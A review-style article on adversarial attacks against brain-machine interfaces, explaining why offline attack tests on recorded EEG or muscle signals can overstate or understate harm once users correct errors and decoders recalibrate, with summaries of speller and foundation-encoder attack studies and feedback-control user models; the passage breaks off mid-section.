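# Adversarial attacks on brain-machine interfaces whose users and decoders adapt

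## How a brain-machine interface works as a feedback loop

A brain-machine interface, or brain-computer interface, turns recorded neural signals into commands for a device and shows the user the result. People with paralysis have used them to move cursors, type, produce synthetic speech and control robotic limbs. Some interfaces read brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), which requires no surgery but gives a blurred signal. Others use electrode grids on the surface of the brain, or arrays of fine electrodes inside the cortex that pick up the firing of individual neurons. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, lists implants from Synchron and Neuralink among current devices, alongside consumer EEG headbands and wristbands that read muscle signals.

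All of these devices need a decoder, the algorithm that maps recorded signals to a command. The decoder is usually a machine learning model, and an attacker who can alter its inputs or training data may be able to change what the device does. The same is true of an image classifier, but the user of a brain-machine interface watches the output as it appears, reacts to it almost at once, and builds habits around it over days.

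### One cursor movement

In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues worked with a clinical-trial participant called T5, who has two 96-electrode arrays in the hand area of his motor cortex. When a target appears on a screen, T5 attempts to move his hand as if pushing a joystick towards it. This changes the firing rates of the neurons near the electrodes. Many of these neurons have a preferred direction. They fire most when he intends to move that way and less as his intended direction turns away from it.

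The interface converts this activity into numbers. Typical decoders count spikes in bins of 50 to 100 milliseconds (Shanechi, Orsborn and Carmena, 2016, *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling*), so the user can change the command once per bin. T5's linear decoder multiplies each channel's activity by a weight and adds up the products to get a cursor velocity. T5 sees where the cursor has moved and adjusts his attempt. To select the target, he either produces a neural "click", which a separate decoder detects, or holds the cursor over the target for long enough.

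Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, gives a compact notation for this loop. He wrote it for muscle signals, but it serves equally well for neural ones:

$$u_t = U_t(x_t, \xi_t), \qquad y_t = D_t u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the task at time $t$ (where the target and the cursor are), $u_t$ is the vector of signals that the user produces, $\xi_t$ is internal noise, and $y_t$ is the cursor velocity. The matrix $D_t$ is the decoder, and the function $U_t$ is the encoder, which maps what the user intends and sees to the signals they produce. In what engineers call closed-loop operation, the velocity $y_t$ moves the cursor, the new cursor position becomes part of $x_{t+1}$, and the user's next signal depends on $x_{t+1}$.

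Changing the decoder changes the cursor's path, which changes what the user sees and, in turn, the signals $u_t$, even if the encoder $U_t$ stays the same. A recording of $u_t$ therefore depends on the cursor path that the user was watching at the time. Replaying it through a different decoder, or with a perturbation added, pairs the signals with a path that the user never saw.

### Correction, user learning and decoder adaptation

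The fastest response in the loop is correction within a movement. If the cursor veers left of the target, the user pushes right. Shanechi and colleagues, who ran their experiments with a rhesus monkey, modelled the brain as a feedback controller whose command depends on the gap between the displayed cursor and the target. This correction doesn't require any lasting change in the user, because the encoder stays the same and only its input differs.

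User learning is a lasting change in the encoder. Suppose a decoder turns every movement 30 degrees clockwise. At first the user sets off in the wrong direction and corrects on the way. After practice the user aims 30 degrees anticlockwise from the start, and the cursor goes straight. If somebody then removes the rotation, the next movements miss by up to 30 degrees in the opposite direction, an error known as an after-effect. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023) report in their review, *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, that such learning can take hours to days of practice, depending on the type of signal. They describe an experiment on an interface driven by body movements in which people's internal model converged towards the inverse of a fixed decoder, as in the rotation example. They also report that users quickly regain their skill with a stable brain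 interface each day.

The decoder can also adapt. Decoder adaptation, or recalibration, updates the decoder's parameters from data collected during use, usually to compensate for drift, the gradual change in the signals or in their relation to intention. Wilson and colleagues measured drift across 73 of T5's sessions over five years. Baseline firing rates can shift within minutes, and preferred directions often change over days. A decoder one to two weeks out of date added a constant push to the cursor, with a median size of about 0.79 of the user's full effort, which made control almost impossible. The angle between the weights of decoders fitted at different times, a measure of how far the tuning had turned, rose from about 41 degrees within a session to 71 degrees after one to two weeks.

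One example of decoder adaptation is T5's month of use without any supervised retraining. In ordinary recalibration, the user follows a set sequence of targets, which gives the software correct labels but keeps the user from doing anything else. Wilson and colleagues instead inferred from the cursor's path where T5 had probably been heading, and refitted the decoder after each block of use as though those guesses were correct. The drift they had to track did not move steadily in one direction. A decoder left fixed from the first day, apart from a correction for constant bias, took 6.83 seconds per target on day 14 and 3.61 on day 28, presumably because T5's neural activity had moved back towards its earlier pattern.

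Recalibration usually happens on a timescale of minutes to weeks, but engineers can choose a different pace. Shanechi and colleagues built a decoder that updates its parameters every 5 milliseconds, whereas earlier methods refitted theirs every 90 seconds or after several minutes of data. When the user learns while the decoder adapts, researchers call the process co-adaptation. The relative speed of the two matters, and Madduri and colleagues cite experiments in which users struggled to control interfaces that adapted rapidly.

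The user's corrections also help the decoder adapt. When Wilson and colleagues tested their target-guessing method on recorded data, it failed once the tuning had turned by more than roughly 90 degrees. In closed-loop simulation, the same method repaired decoders that started at least 70 degrees out. The two tests differ in more than the presence of a user, so the comparison is loose, but the team's explanation is persuasive. A user who can see the cursor keeps steering it back towards the target, so even a bad decoder's output contains information about the target's location. A recording made with a different decoder doesn't contain these corrections.

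### Discrete and continuous interfaces

How much a user can correct depends on the interface's output. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review of speech interfaces, traces communication devices from early spellers, which offered discrete choices, to cursors with continuous control. Many spellers rely on the P300, an EEG response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person notices an event they were waiting for. Letters flash on a screen, and the interface picks the letter whose flashes produced the response. The user learns of a mistake only when the wrong letter appears, and must then delete it and start again. With a cursor or a prosthetic hand, the user can see an error while it is still growing and correct it during the movement.

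*User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces* (Hahne, Markovic and Farina, 2017) shows how much this can matter in an experiment with muscle signals. Ten able-bodied people and one person with an amputated forearm moved a cursor by tensing their forearm muscles, using one of two decoders. The regression decoder could place the cursor anywhere on the screen. The classifier chose among eight directions or rest, and varied only the distance from the centre continuously. The experimenters added noise to one of the eight electrode channels and measured error in units of the distance that a maximal contraction would move the cursor.

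On recorded data, the two decoders looked about equally sensitive to sudden noise, which raised the error by 0.43 for the classifier and 0.33 for the regression, a difference that was not statistically significant. With able-bodied users in the loop, the classifier's error rose from 0.12 to 0.49 and stayed there. The regression's error rose from 0.05 to a peak of 0.19 about one second after the noise began, then fell to 0.08, which was not significantly above the starting level. Hahne and colleagues suggest that a classifier gives users too little feedback, since a corrective attempt has no visible effect on direction until it crosses the boundary between two classes. They add that for some disturbances there may be no muscle pattern that corrects the classifier's output.

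This is not evidence that continuous interfaces resist attack, because the participants knew about the noise and were told to compensate for it, and the noise was random, whereas an attacker would pick the disturbance that is hardest to correct. The participant with the amputation also gained much less from the regression, ending at an error of 0.18 against 0.21 with the classifier. Many real interfaces combine continuous and discrete control. T5's cursor is continuous and his click is discrete, so he can steer against a push on the cursor but can only undo a false click afterwards.

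### Muscle signals as a stand-in

Much of the best evidence on co-adaptation comes from myoelectric interfaces, which read the electrical activity of muscles. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, explains that they suit the study of the loop because many signals drive a movement with few dimensions, and the user sees the result and can adapt to it. They also need no surgery, so a laboratory can recruit more people than it could with implants. In her experiment, fourteen people each wore 64 electrodes on the forearm and used them to make a cursor follow a moving target in five-minute trials. The decoder started from random weights and updated every 20 seconds. The task also allows comparisons between recorded and live use. *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025), a study of privacy, reanalysed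 the recordings from this task and then ran an adapted version with live users.

Using muscle signals in place of brain signals leaves several things untested. An able-bodied person feels the arm contract, whereas someone with a cortical implant and a paralysed hand may have little feedback besides the screen. The effect of this difference may be large. Hahne and colleagues report that their participant with an amputation, who had no hand to feel, particularly needed a live display of his muscle signals in training, and even with it could not reliably produce combined movements. Muscle recordings also don't reproduce the cortical drift caused by the loss and retuning of individual neurons, and a five-minute trial is too short to show much about learning over weeks. The experiment also doesn't cleanly isolate the user's part, since Waggoner shows that the method used to estimate the encoder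 can give the same answer whether or not the user is changing.

Researchers can also replace the person with a user model, a mathematical description of how the user corrects errors and learns. *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026) used a virtual user that learned by trial and error to work with a muscle-signal decoder. The virtual user needed between 162 million and 260 million training steps to get within 5 per cent of its best performance. The behaviour it ends up with may resemble a person's, but because it needed so many steps, its rate of learning should not be used to estimate how fast a person learns.

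### The vocabulary of attacks

A perturbation is a change that an attacker or experimenter makes to a signal, to the feedback or to recalibration data. It is adversarial when the attacker computes it to produce a wrong or harmful output, rather than drawing it at random. In the notation above, an attacker who adds $\delta_t$ to the signal makes the decoder compute $D_t(u_t + \delta_t)$. The perturbation budget limits the size of $\delta_t$, for instance by requiring $\lVert \delta_t \rVert \le \varepsilon$ in every time bin. It can also cap the number of channels or the total energy. These choices are mostly a matter of convenience for a recording of fixed length, but the budget for a device in daily use must also account for duration, because a perturbation that is tiny in any one bin can continue for weeks.

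Evasion alters the inputs to a trained decoder so that its output is wrong, while poisoning alters the data a decoder learns from, so that the decoder itself is wrong and stays wrong after the attacker has left. The two are easy to tell apart if the decoder never changes after its first calibration, but if it recalibrates during use, a single altered signal can do both, because it misdirects the cursor immediately and then becomes part of the data for the next recalibration.

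An attacker can also manipulate what the user perceives, without tampering with the decoder's inputs or training data. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes adversarial attacks, which feed crafted inputs to a machine-learning system, from misleading stimuli, which an attacker presents to the user to evoke a particular neural response. False feedback, such as a cursor drawn slightly away from its true position, has a similar effect. The decoder then receives genuine signals that the user produced in response to false information.

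Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the decoder's structure and parameters and can calculate which perturbation does the most damage. A black-box attacker can only observe which outputs follow from which inputs and has to infer the rest. Both terms come from settings in which the decoder is the whole system. In a closed loop, the attacker also needs some idea of how the user will respond, and can't look this up the way they could look up a decoder's parameters. An adaptation-aware attack is chosen using a model of how the user, the decoder or both will respond over time, so it depends on an estimate even when the attacker knows the decoder completely.

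### Why the response changes the test

A static attack test perturbs recorded signals and scores the decoder's output, so it doesn't measure how the result changes when the user and the decoder respond. Studies without an attacker suggest that tests on recorded data can either overestimate or underestimate live performance. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that offline analysis can overestimate it, partly because such analysis often relies on tidy, pre-cut trials and on data from later in the recording. Hahne's regression decoder, however, did far better with a person in the loop than expected from its offline score.

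A made-up example shows how the same thing could happen under attack. A cursor moves along a line, and an attacker pushes it 0.5 cm to the right at every step. In a static test, which replays 20 recorded steps with the push added, the cursor ends 10 cm from where it should be. But if a user closes a quarter of the remaining distance at each step, the error settles where the push and the correction balance, at 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 cm, so the static test overstates the harm fivefold. Suppose the user then practises for some days until a steady leftward effort cancels the push completely and the error is zero. When the attacker stops, the user keeps making that effort out of habit, and the cursor settles 2 cm to the left of the target until the user unlearns it. A static test would miss this error because the perturbation is now zero. If the decoder had also been refitting itself during those days,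 its weights might now include part of the offset, and the user could not remove the error just by going back to old habits.

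## What attack tests on recorded signals measure and miss

Static attack tests are easy to run and repeat, and they put nobody at risk. Their results describe the decoder fairly well, but they describe the user only under strong assumptions.

### The test as an optimisation problem

Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, give a typical formal version. Let $u$ be one recorded trial, $y$ the command that the user intended, and $D$ a decoder that no longer changes. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the decoder most wrong about this trial:

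$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(D(u+\delta),\,y\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The loss $L$ is large when the decoder gives the correct command a low probability. The constraint prevents any sample on any channel from changing by more than $\varepsilon$. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a command $a$ and minimises $L(D(u+\delta),a)$ instead. The score is the decoder's accuracy on the perturbed trials or, for a targeted attack, the share of trials in which the decoder outputs $a$.

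The fast gradient sign method approximately solves the problem in one step. It computes how the loss changes with each sample of the recording, then moves every sample up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one.

In live use, a perturbed command also changes the next state of the task, to which the user then responds:

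$$x_{t+1}=g\big(x_t,\;D_t(u_t+\delta_t)\big)$$

The function $g$ describes how a command moves the cursor or changes the text. In a static attack test, the signals are a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker's problem splits into separate problems, one for each trial. That split relies on several assumptions about the user:

- The user would have produced the same signals whatever appeared on the screen.
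- The user learns nothing, so the encoder is the same in the last trial as in the first.
- A wrong output doesn't change what the user wants to do next. In reality, someone who sees a wrong letter usually wants to delete it.
- The user carries on, however bad the output becomes.
- All errors cost the user the same, whether they put a stray letter in a draft or turn a wheelchair the wrong way.

In the untargeted version, the attacker also has the label $y$, and so in effect knows what the user is trying to do. The label is in the data file, but a live attacker would have to guess it.

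A perturbation that is invisible in the EEG traces can be obvious to the user, who sees its effect on the letters or cursor on the screen. Researchers often justify a small budget by arguing that nobody would notice the perturbation, but this may be true only of somebody inspecting the traces.

### The 2020 speller study

In an early and influential study, *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020), Zhang, Wu and colleagues attacked two kinds of EEG speller using public recordings. The first was a P300 speller, which flashes the rows and columns of a six-by-six grid and picks the character where the row and column with the strongest responses cross. The recordings came from two people, with 100 test characters each. At the slowest setting, each row and column flashed 15 times and one character took 31.5 seconds.

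Many earlier attacks on time series needed the complete recording to compute a perturbation, so a real system would have acted before the perturbation was ready. Zhang and colleagues instead prepared a fixed template, a waveform lasting 350 milliseconds. To build it, they took training responses to flashes that didn't contain the user's letter, found the change that would make the decoder mistake each response for a P300, and combined these changes. They then added the template to the test recordings whenever the row or column containing the attacker's chosen letter flashed. The attacker didn't need to know which letter the user wanted.

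The second speller used steady-state visual evoked potentials. Each of its 40 characters flickers at its own rate, between 8 and 15.8 times a second, and looking at one produces an EEG oscillation at the same rate. The team built a template for each character from one block of a person's data and tested it on the other five blocks. The table gives the results for both P300 users and for three of the eight users of this second speller.

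| Speller and user | Correct characters before attack | Correct characters under attack | Attacker's character |
|---|---|---|---|
| P300, user A, 5 flashes | 64% | 7% | 83% |
| P300, user A, 15 flashes | 91% | 4% | 95% |
| P300, user B, 5 flashes | 79% | 11% | 71% |
| P300, user B, 15 flashes | 93% | 5% | 91% |
| Flicker, user 26 | 90% | 3% | 100% |
| Flicker, user 3 | 88% | 44% | 58% |
| Flicker, user 25 | 90% | 78% | 17% |

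The EEG had more than 100 times the power of the perturbation in the altered stretches of P300 signal. Random noise of the same energy barely affected the P300 speller, so the damage came from the shape of the perturbation's waveform. Repeating the flashes, the usual remedy for a noisy signal, made the attack more reliable because each repetition gave the attacker another chance to insert the template.

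The flicker speller results warrant more caution. Zhang and colleagues used the eight best baseline performers out of 35, and the attack was less effective on two of them, which the team attributed to individual differences. The speller was also sensitive to ordinary periodic noise. A sine wave at a randomly chosen flicker rate, with about the same energy as the attack, reduced one user's accuracy from 80 to 48 per cent.

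In the P300 speller, the user's score rose quickly and the attacker's fell quickly as the delay between the flash and the template grew. The flicker attack still worked fairly well when delayed, probably because a sine wave has the same frequency wherever it starts, whereas a P300 template has to line up with one particular flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding the flash timing might help defend against the attack, but they warn that attackers may find perturbations that don't depend on it.

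Zhang and colleagues also write that a user who kept seeing the wrong characters would most likely stop using the speller. For somebody with no other means of communication, stopping could be worse than the errors, because doctors might conclude that the patient is unable to communicate. The static score does not reflect this possibility. At 15 flashes, 100 test characters represent about 52 minutes of typing, and a score of 4 per cent is calculated as if the user kept typing the whole time.

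A patient attacker would probably be less conspicuous, for example by attacking only one character in ten. User A's speller gets 9 per cent of characters wrong without any interference. This attack would raise the error rate to about 18 per cent, which the user might put down to tiredness or a badly placed electrode. It would look weak on a static test, but it could still change an important word.

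### Attack tests in 2026

More recent tests make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. Cong and colleagues list attacks limited to a few channels or moments, attacks with physical constraints, and black-box attacks. They study whether a decoder is protected when part of it is public and the rest is kept private.

Laboratories now release EEG foundation encoders, large networks trained on recordings from many people, which others can download and adapt to their own tasks. Linear probing, the method that needs the least computation, leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a final layer, while full fine-tuning retrains the whole network. In the study, the attacker has the public encoder and 20 labelled examples of each class, but cannot see or query the private decoder.

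The attack builds a rough substitute for the missing final layer. It passes the labelled examples through the encoder and averages the results for each class to get a prototype. Before averaging, it rescales the directions in which examples of the same class vary most, so that this variation doesn't dominate the comparison. It scores a new trial for each class by how closely the trial resembles that class's prototype. One gradient step then pushes the trial away from its correct class, changing each sample by at most 0.1 standard deviations.

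Cong and colleagues tried this on imagined movement, emotion recognition and seizure detection. Across 36 combinations of task, encoder and training method, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) fell by 22.9 percentage points. It fell by 31.8 points with linear probing and 14.0 with full fine-tuning, which makes sense because full fine-tuning moves the private decoder further from the public one. The smallest fall was 3.4 points, for a fine-tuned seizure detector, while an encoder built specifically for imagined movement lost between 44 and 60 points. When the labelled examples came from one person in a different dataset, the average loss across six decoders was still 16.7 points.

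This is good evidence that a private final layer gives limited protection, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a user. The attack uses the true label of every trial, and in one four-class test it drove accuracy from 54 per cent to 2, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. An attacker who did not know the intended movement would need another method, such as pushing every trial towards one fixed command, as the speller templates do. The perturbation also depends on the whole trial, so the attacker would have to hold back several seconds of signal before changing it. Several of the decoders were also poor without any attack, and those for imagined movement got between 41 and 58 per cent of trials right when tested on people whose data they had not seen.

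Tests on recorded signals leave out the user's response to the device, which matters more for some tasks than others. A replayed recording is a reasonable approximation to the normal use of a seizure detector, at least one that only raises an alarm, because the user doesn't have to control it. It is a worse approximation for a cursor or a speller, where the user's response is a large part of how the device works.

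### Did "Breaking the Loop" close the loop?

In *Breaking the Loop*, Kanthavel and Dhaya (2025) argue that an attack on EEG signals can distort the feedback a user receives and so increase the mismatch between user and decoder over time. They had no human participants and instead perturbed public recordings. They also mention a closed-loop simulation in which reinforcement learning agents, trained on EEG inputs, move or select a cursor. They don't describe how a simulated user reacts to a wrong output, what reward the agents receive or how often the system updates.

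Kanthavel and Dhaya report one accuracy for each combination of decoder and attack, as in a static test, so none of the results shows change over time. Their other main measure, "user intent misalignment", is the error rate despite its name, since they define it as the number of wrong predictions divided by all predictions.

The figures are also inconsistent. If misalignment is the error rate, it should equal 100 minus the accuracy. Without an attack, the LSTM decoder, a network designed for sequences, has an accuracy of 85.2 per cent, so its misalignment should be 14.8 per cent, but the reported figure is 5.3. Under the one-step gradient attack, accuracy is 62.7 per cent and misalignment is 39.1, which nearly agree. The reported rise in misalignment makes the attack look considerably worse than the fall in accuracy does. The abstract gives a loss of accuracy of up to 30 per cent, but the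 largest in the results is 22.5 percentage points. Kanthavel and Dhaya also don't say which of their datasets these numbers come from.

The defence results have a similar problem. The restored accuracies of 78.6, 74.3 and 83.1 per cent appear in one place as the results of three defences and in another as the results for three decoders, so they can't safely be used to rank the defences or the decoders.

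These numbers support only the claim that deep networks for EEG can lose about 20 points of accuracy to small gradient-based perturbations, which fits what Cong and colleagues found with a more restricted attacker. It is plausible that feedback makes the damage grow, but the paper supports this with only a diagram and an argument, not measurements.

### Offline accuracy and live control

Static attack tests would be easier to interpret if accuracy on recordings predicted how well people control a device. Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from studies of muscle-signal interfaces without an attacker. In *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (Hariri, Englehart and Scheme, 2026), sixteen able-bodied people moved a cursor to targets using nine decoders. Six decoders had learned only from 306 other people's muscle signals. The other three had learned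 from the participant's own signals, recorded at the start of the session, either alone or in addition to the other people's data. Participants attempted 36 targets with each decoder without knowing which one they were using.

On recorded data, the best personally calibrated decoder got 90.6 per cent right and the best uncalibrated one 73.1 per cent. In live use, the calibrated decoder completed 67.2 per cent of the targets and the uncalibrated one 71.0 per cent, a difference well within chance. Across the nine decoders, the correlation between offline accuracy and completion rate was −0.27, which was also indistinguishable from zero. The relationship did not appear within individual participants either, where the median correlation was 0.08. The uncalibrated decoders produced straighter and steadier cursor paths than the calibrated ones in all sixteen people.

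Hariri and colleagues suggest that people produce different signals when following on-screen prompts for calibration than when chasing a target. They also point out that the same error rate can have very different consequences depending on when the errors happen. A wrong direction halfway to a target may need only a small correction, but one on arrival can push the cursor out of the target and restart the time it must stay there.

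Completion rates in the study varied widely between people, so failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. The two groups of decoders used different speed settings, and all participants practised with an uncalibrated decoder first, which may have favoured the uncalibrated group. Five of the six uncalibrated decoders scored within two points of one another offline, leaving little chance of detecting a relationship among them.

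Even so, live users apparently coped with the 17.5-point gap between the best decoders of each kind, which is not far below the average loss that Cong and colleagues caused. A 23-point loss under attack could still be harmful, because an attacker would choose errors that are harder to cope with. But a table of accuracies under attack can't show which losses users will cope with. This objection applies much less to the P300 speller results, because even a user skilled at correcting errors can't produce a usable sentence when 96 per cent of the characters are wrong.

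One of Hariri's decoders also adapted during use, rescaling the signal using running estimates of each channel's average and spread. It was by far the worst on recorded data, at 59.9 per cent, but completed 69.4 per cent of targets live, more than any of the calibrated decoders. Its score on recorded data suffered because of the order of the recording, which began with three seconds of rest, followed by one gesture at a time. When the first gesture arrived, the running estimates came almost entirely from rest. The order of the test data could easily distort attack tests on adapting decoders in the same way, with or without a perturbation.

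*Neural Recording Power Optimization Through Machine Learning Guided Resolution Reconfiguration* (Pandey, Vaish and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of degrading the signal to reduce the power that recording electronics consume. One switches off the less useful channels, and the other keeps every channel but records the less useful ones with more noise. Five people then controlled a cursor using five channels of forearm muscle signals.

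The team reports that in live use, people did better with noisy channels, relative to missing ones, than the recordings suggested. They attribute this to users adapting more easily when every channel still carries some information. With only one channel left, people could no longer control the cursor in two dimensions. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the user's contribution, because the team refitted the decoder before each block, and only five people took part. Still, it shows why two perturbations with similar offline scores might deserve different concern, since the user may be able to compensate for only one of them.

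Pandey and colleagues also had to use a different measure for their simulations, which was how far the simulated path strayed from a straight line. In live tests, they measured the time taken to reach a target and return, but a recording's length is fixed, so replaying it can't show a movement getting slower. For the same reason, a replay couldn't show the main effect of an attack that made every movement take twice as long.

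### Where a static test overstates the harm

Users can remove much of the error by correcting during a movement, as in the earlier example of the steadily pushed cursor. Correction works best with continuous control and against slow, steady disturbances. It helped users of Hahne's classifier far less.

Compensation takes longer but can be more complete. If an attacker adds a constant perturbation $\delta$ to the input of a linear decoder, the cursor gets an extra velocity $D\delta$. The user can cancel it by producing additional activity $v$ such that

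$$Dv=-D\delta$$

With T5's 192 electrodes and a two-dimensional cursor, many patterns $v$ satisfy this equation, although T5 may be able to produce only some of them. If the perturbation changes unpredictably in every time bin, he can't prepare a $v$ in advance. If it swamps the channels he relies on, there may be no usable $v$.

Giving up also limits the number of wrong commands. A user who abandons a speller after three wrong letters never sees the other 97 in the test set. The static score then overstates the danger of a false message, because stopping prevents most of it. It does not overstate the loss of communication, since the attack has already made the user give up the speller.

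### Where a static test understates the harm

Errors can cost much more than their share of the trials. Consider a speller with a delete key, and suppose that each selection is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. A wrong letter has to be deleted, and a failed deletion adds another wrong letter. The average number of selections needed for one correct letter is then

$$\frac{1}{2p-1}\qquad\text{for } p>\tfrac12$$

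At 91 per cent accuracy, each letter takes an average of about 1.2 selections, or 38 seconds on the slow P300 speller. At 60 per cent, it takes five selections, or more than two and a half minutes. This one-third drop in accuracy quadruples the time per letter. At 50 per cent or below, the user makes no progress on average.

Correction itself can make matters worse if it comes too late. Suppose that a cursor's error $e_t$ changes in steps of 100 milliseconds, and that the user removes 40 per cent of the error seen 200 milliseconds earlier, while an attacker pushes the cursor by $b_t$:

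$$e_{t+1}=e_t-0.4\,e_{t-2}+b_t$$

Suppose the push varies smoothly between 0.5 cm in one direction and 0.5 cm in the other, completing a cycle every 1.2 seconds. If the user doesn't respond, the cursor swings about 1 cm either side of its average path. If the user tries to correct the error, the swings settle at about 3 cm, because each correction arrives when the error is already reversing. These numbers are only an illustration, since a real person might notice the rhythm and stop correcting for it. But in this model, replaying a recording would show swings only about a third as large as those the user would experience.

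A static test also misses harms that come from learning, because neither its user nor its decoder changes. It can't show the after-effects of a steady push or the poisoning of a decoder that recalibrates from perturbed signals. T5's recalibration method could be vulnerable to poisoning because it relies on targets inferred from the cursor's path. An attacker who bends the path could also corrupt the labels that the decoder learns from.

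Even a simple adaptive step can let a brief disturbance affect later decisions. The running averages in Hariri's adapting decoder depended on everything it had received since the session began, and a few seconds of ordinary rest distorted its later decisions. An attacker could perturb the signal while the user is resting and giving no commands, and so affect the movements that follow. A static test that scores each trial separately would record no error during the rest period and would treat the later, unperturbed movements as clean data.

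## Modelling a user who corrects errors and learns

A user model needs at least two parts, one for correction within a movement and one for learning from one movement to the next.

### The user as a feedback controller

Most models of how users correct errors borrow from optimal feedback control, a branch of engineering that works out what a controller should do at each moment to keep errors small without too much effort. In these models, the user's brain is the controller that moves the cursor.

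Shanechi and colleagues wrote down the following cost for a monkey moving a cursor to a target:

$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Big(\lVert d_t-d^*\rVert^2+w_v\lVert v_t\rVert^2+w_r\lVert u_t\rVert^2\Big)$$

The cursor's position is $d_t$, the target's is $d^*$, and $v_t$ is the cursor's velocity. In this formula, $u_t$ is the user's movement command rather than the full set of neural signals. The first term penalises distance from the target. The second penalises speed, because the monkey had to stop on the target for a quarter of a second to earn its reward, and the third penalises effort. If the cursor responds linearly to commands and the noise is Gaussian, the command with the lowest expected cost is

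$$u_t=-L\,(x_t-x^*)$$

where $x_t$ contains the cursor's position and velocity, and $x^*$ is the state of resting on the target. The matrix $L$ depends on the weights $w_v$ and $w_r$ and on how the cursor moves, so a computer can work it out in advance.

A one-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Let $x$ be the distance from the target, let the command $u$ be the cursor's velocity, and let the cost be the total of $x^2+r u^2$ over time. The best command is $u=-kx$ with $k=1/\sqrt r$. The correction gain $k$ measures how strongly the user responds to an error of a given size. A user who gives effort four times the weight should correct half as strongly.

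Real users see the cursor late and imperfectly. In the full theory, the controller therefore combines visual feedback with a forward model, an internal prediction of the effects of its recent commands. Shanechi's team left out the forward model and assumed that the monkey saw the cursor instantly and without noise.

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, found that monkeys predict the cursor's current position. Their two animals took 100 and 133 milliseconds to show a neural response to a new target. The monkeys' commands pointed at the target most accurately from close to the cursor's current position, which they could not yet have seen. If they had steered by the last position they had seen, their commands should have been most accurate from where the cursor was 100 or 133 milliseconds earlier. *Rapid control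 and feedback rates enhance neuroprosthetic control* offers indirect support, because control improved when the decoder accepted commands more often, even though the screen gave feedback no faster.

These predictions can be wrong. Golub and colleagues estimated each monkey's internal model of the interface from its neural activity and compared it with the actual decoder. The mismatch explained about 65 per cent of the cursor's movement errors, in animals that reached nearly every target. A simulated user that treated these errors as random noise could make mistakes of the right size, but it would probably respond wrongly to an attack that changed the decoder's mapping.

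### How well the controller model fits

Shanechi and colleagues tested their model indirectly, by using it to guess what the monkey intended and refitting the decoder to those guesses. The older method rotated each decoded velocity towards the target. Compared with that method, the monkey completed 26 per cent more successful trials per minute, and its reaches took 24 per cent less time. The team also compared two versions of the model. In one, the monkey changed the cursor's velocity gradually, as in a natural movement. In the other, each command set the intended velocity afresh. The second version gave a 21 per cent higher success rate, which is some support for the one-dimensional rule above.

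A better decoder doesn't prove that its user model is better, though. Willett, Young and colleagues (2019) report in *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* that large differences between calibration methods almost vanished in their earlier work once they equalised the decoders' speed and smoothing. Shanechi's decoder produced top speeds 6 per cent higher than the older method's, so part of its advantage may have come from its settings rather than from a more accurate model of the monkey.

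Another indirect test is whether a simulated controller reproduces recorded neural activity. When monkeys start to use an interface, the overall variation in their neurons' firing rises sharply, especially once they stop moving their hands, while the part related to the cursor's movement barely changes. Benyamini and Zacksenhouse (2015), in *Optimal feedback control successfully explains changes in neural modulations*, found a similar pattern in simulated neurons that encoded the signals of an optimal feedback controller.

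Willett and colleagues ran a more direct test with three participants in a clinical trial of implanted interfaces. Their simulated user has the same parts, though it isn't strictly optimal. It receives a delayed view of the cursor, estimates the cursor's present state with a forward model, and issues a command that combines a push towards the target with braking to prevent overshoot. Curves fitted to the individual set the strength of each, and the simulator adds noise that resembles the decoder's.

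The team recorded 134 blocks of four to five minutes over 15 sessions, with different settings for the cursor's speed and smoothing. For each session they fitted the model to one block, then simulated 1,000 movements under the settings used in each of the other blocks. The predictions accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in each of four measures, including the total time per target and the straightness of the path. This is good evidence that a fairly simple model can predict how a person will cope with a changed decoder. However, none of the changes was an attack, and the team had to refit the model with new data each session because the noise varied considerably from day to day.

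Galán and Baker (2015), in *Deafferented controllers*, use the same theory but are more pessimistic. They simulated a healthy controller, one that had lost sensory feedback, and one cut off from both movement and sensation. They question the common assumption that someone with severed pathways will keep producing normal movement commands. Willett's results suggest that a model can still describe the commands such a person does produce, if researchers fit it to that person. A model fitted to healthy volunteers or monkeys is a riskier substitute.

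### A steady push

The one-dimensional rule is enough to show how correction changes the effect of an attack. Suppose the user's correction gain is $k=6$ per second, and an attacker adds a constant velocity of 20 mm/s to the cursor. Ignoring delay, the error follows

$$\dot x=20-6x$$

The error stops growing when the correction equals the push, at $20/6\approx3.3$ mm. It reaches 95 per cent of that value in half a second. Without correction, the cursor would be 20 mm off after one second and 40 mm off after two, so a static test overestimates the damage more as the recording gets longer.

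The offset never disappears under this rule, because the user corrects only while they can see an error. An offset of 3.3 mm could be harmless on a large button but enough to miss a small one.

The gain $k$ also depends on the decoder. If an engineer or an attacker doubles the cursor's speed for every command, $k$ doubles too, unless the user halves their effort. A faster cursor could help defend against a push, since doubling $k$ would shrink the offset to 1.7 mm, but delay limits this defence.

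### Delay without a wrong output

Now remove the push and let the correction act on what the user saw $\tau$ seconds ago:

$$\dot x(t)=-k\,x(t-\tau)$$

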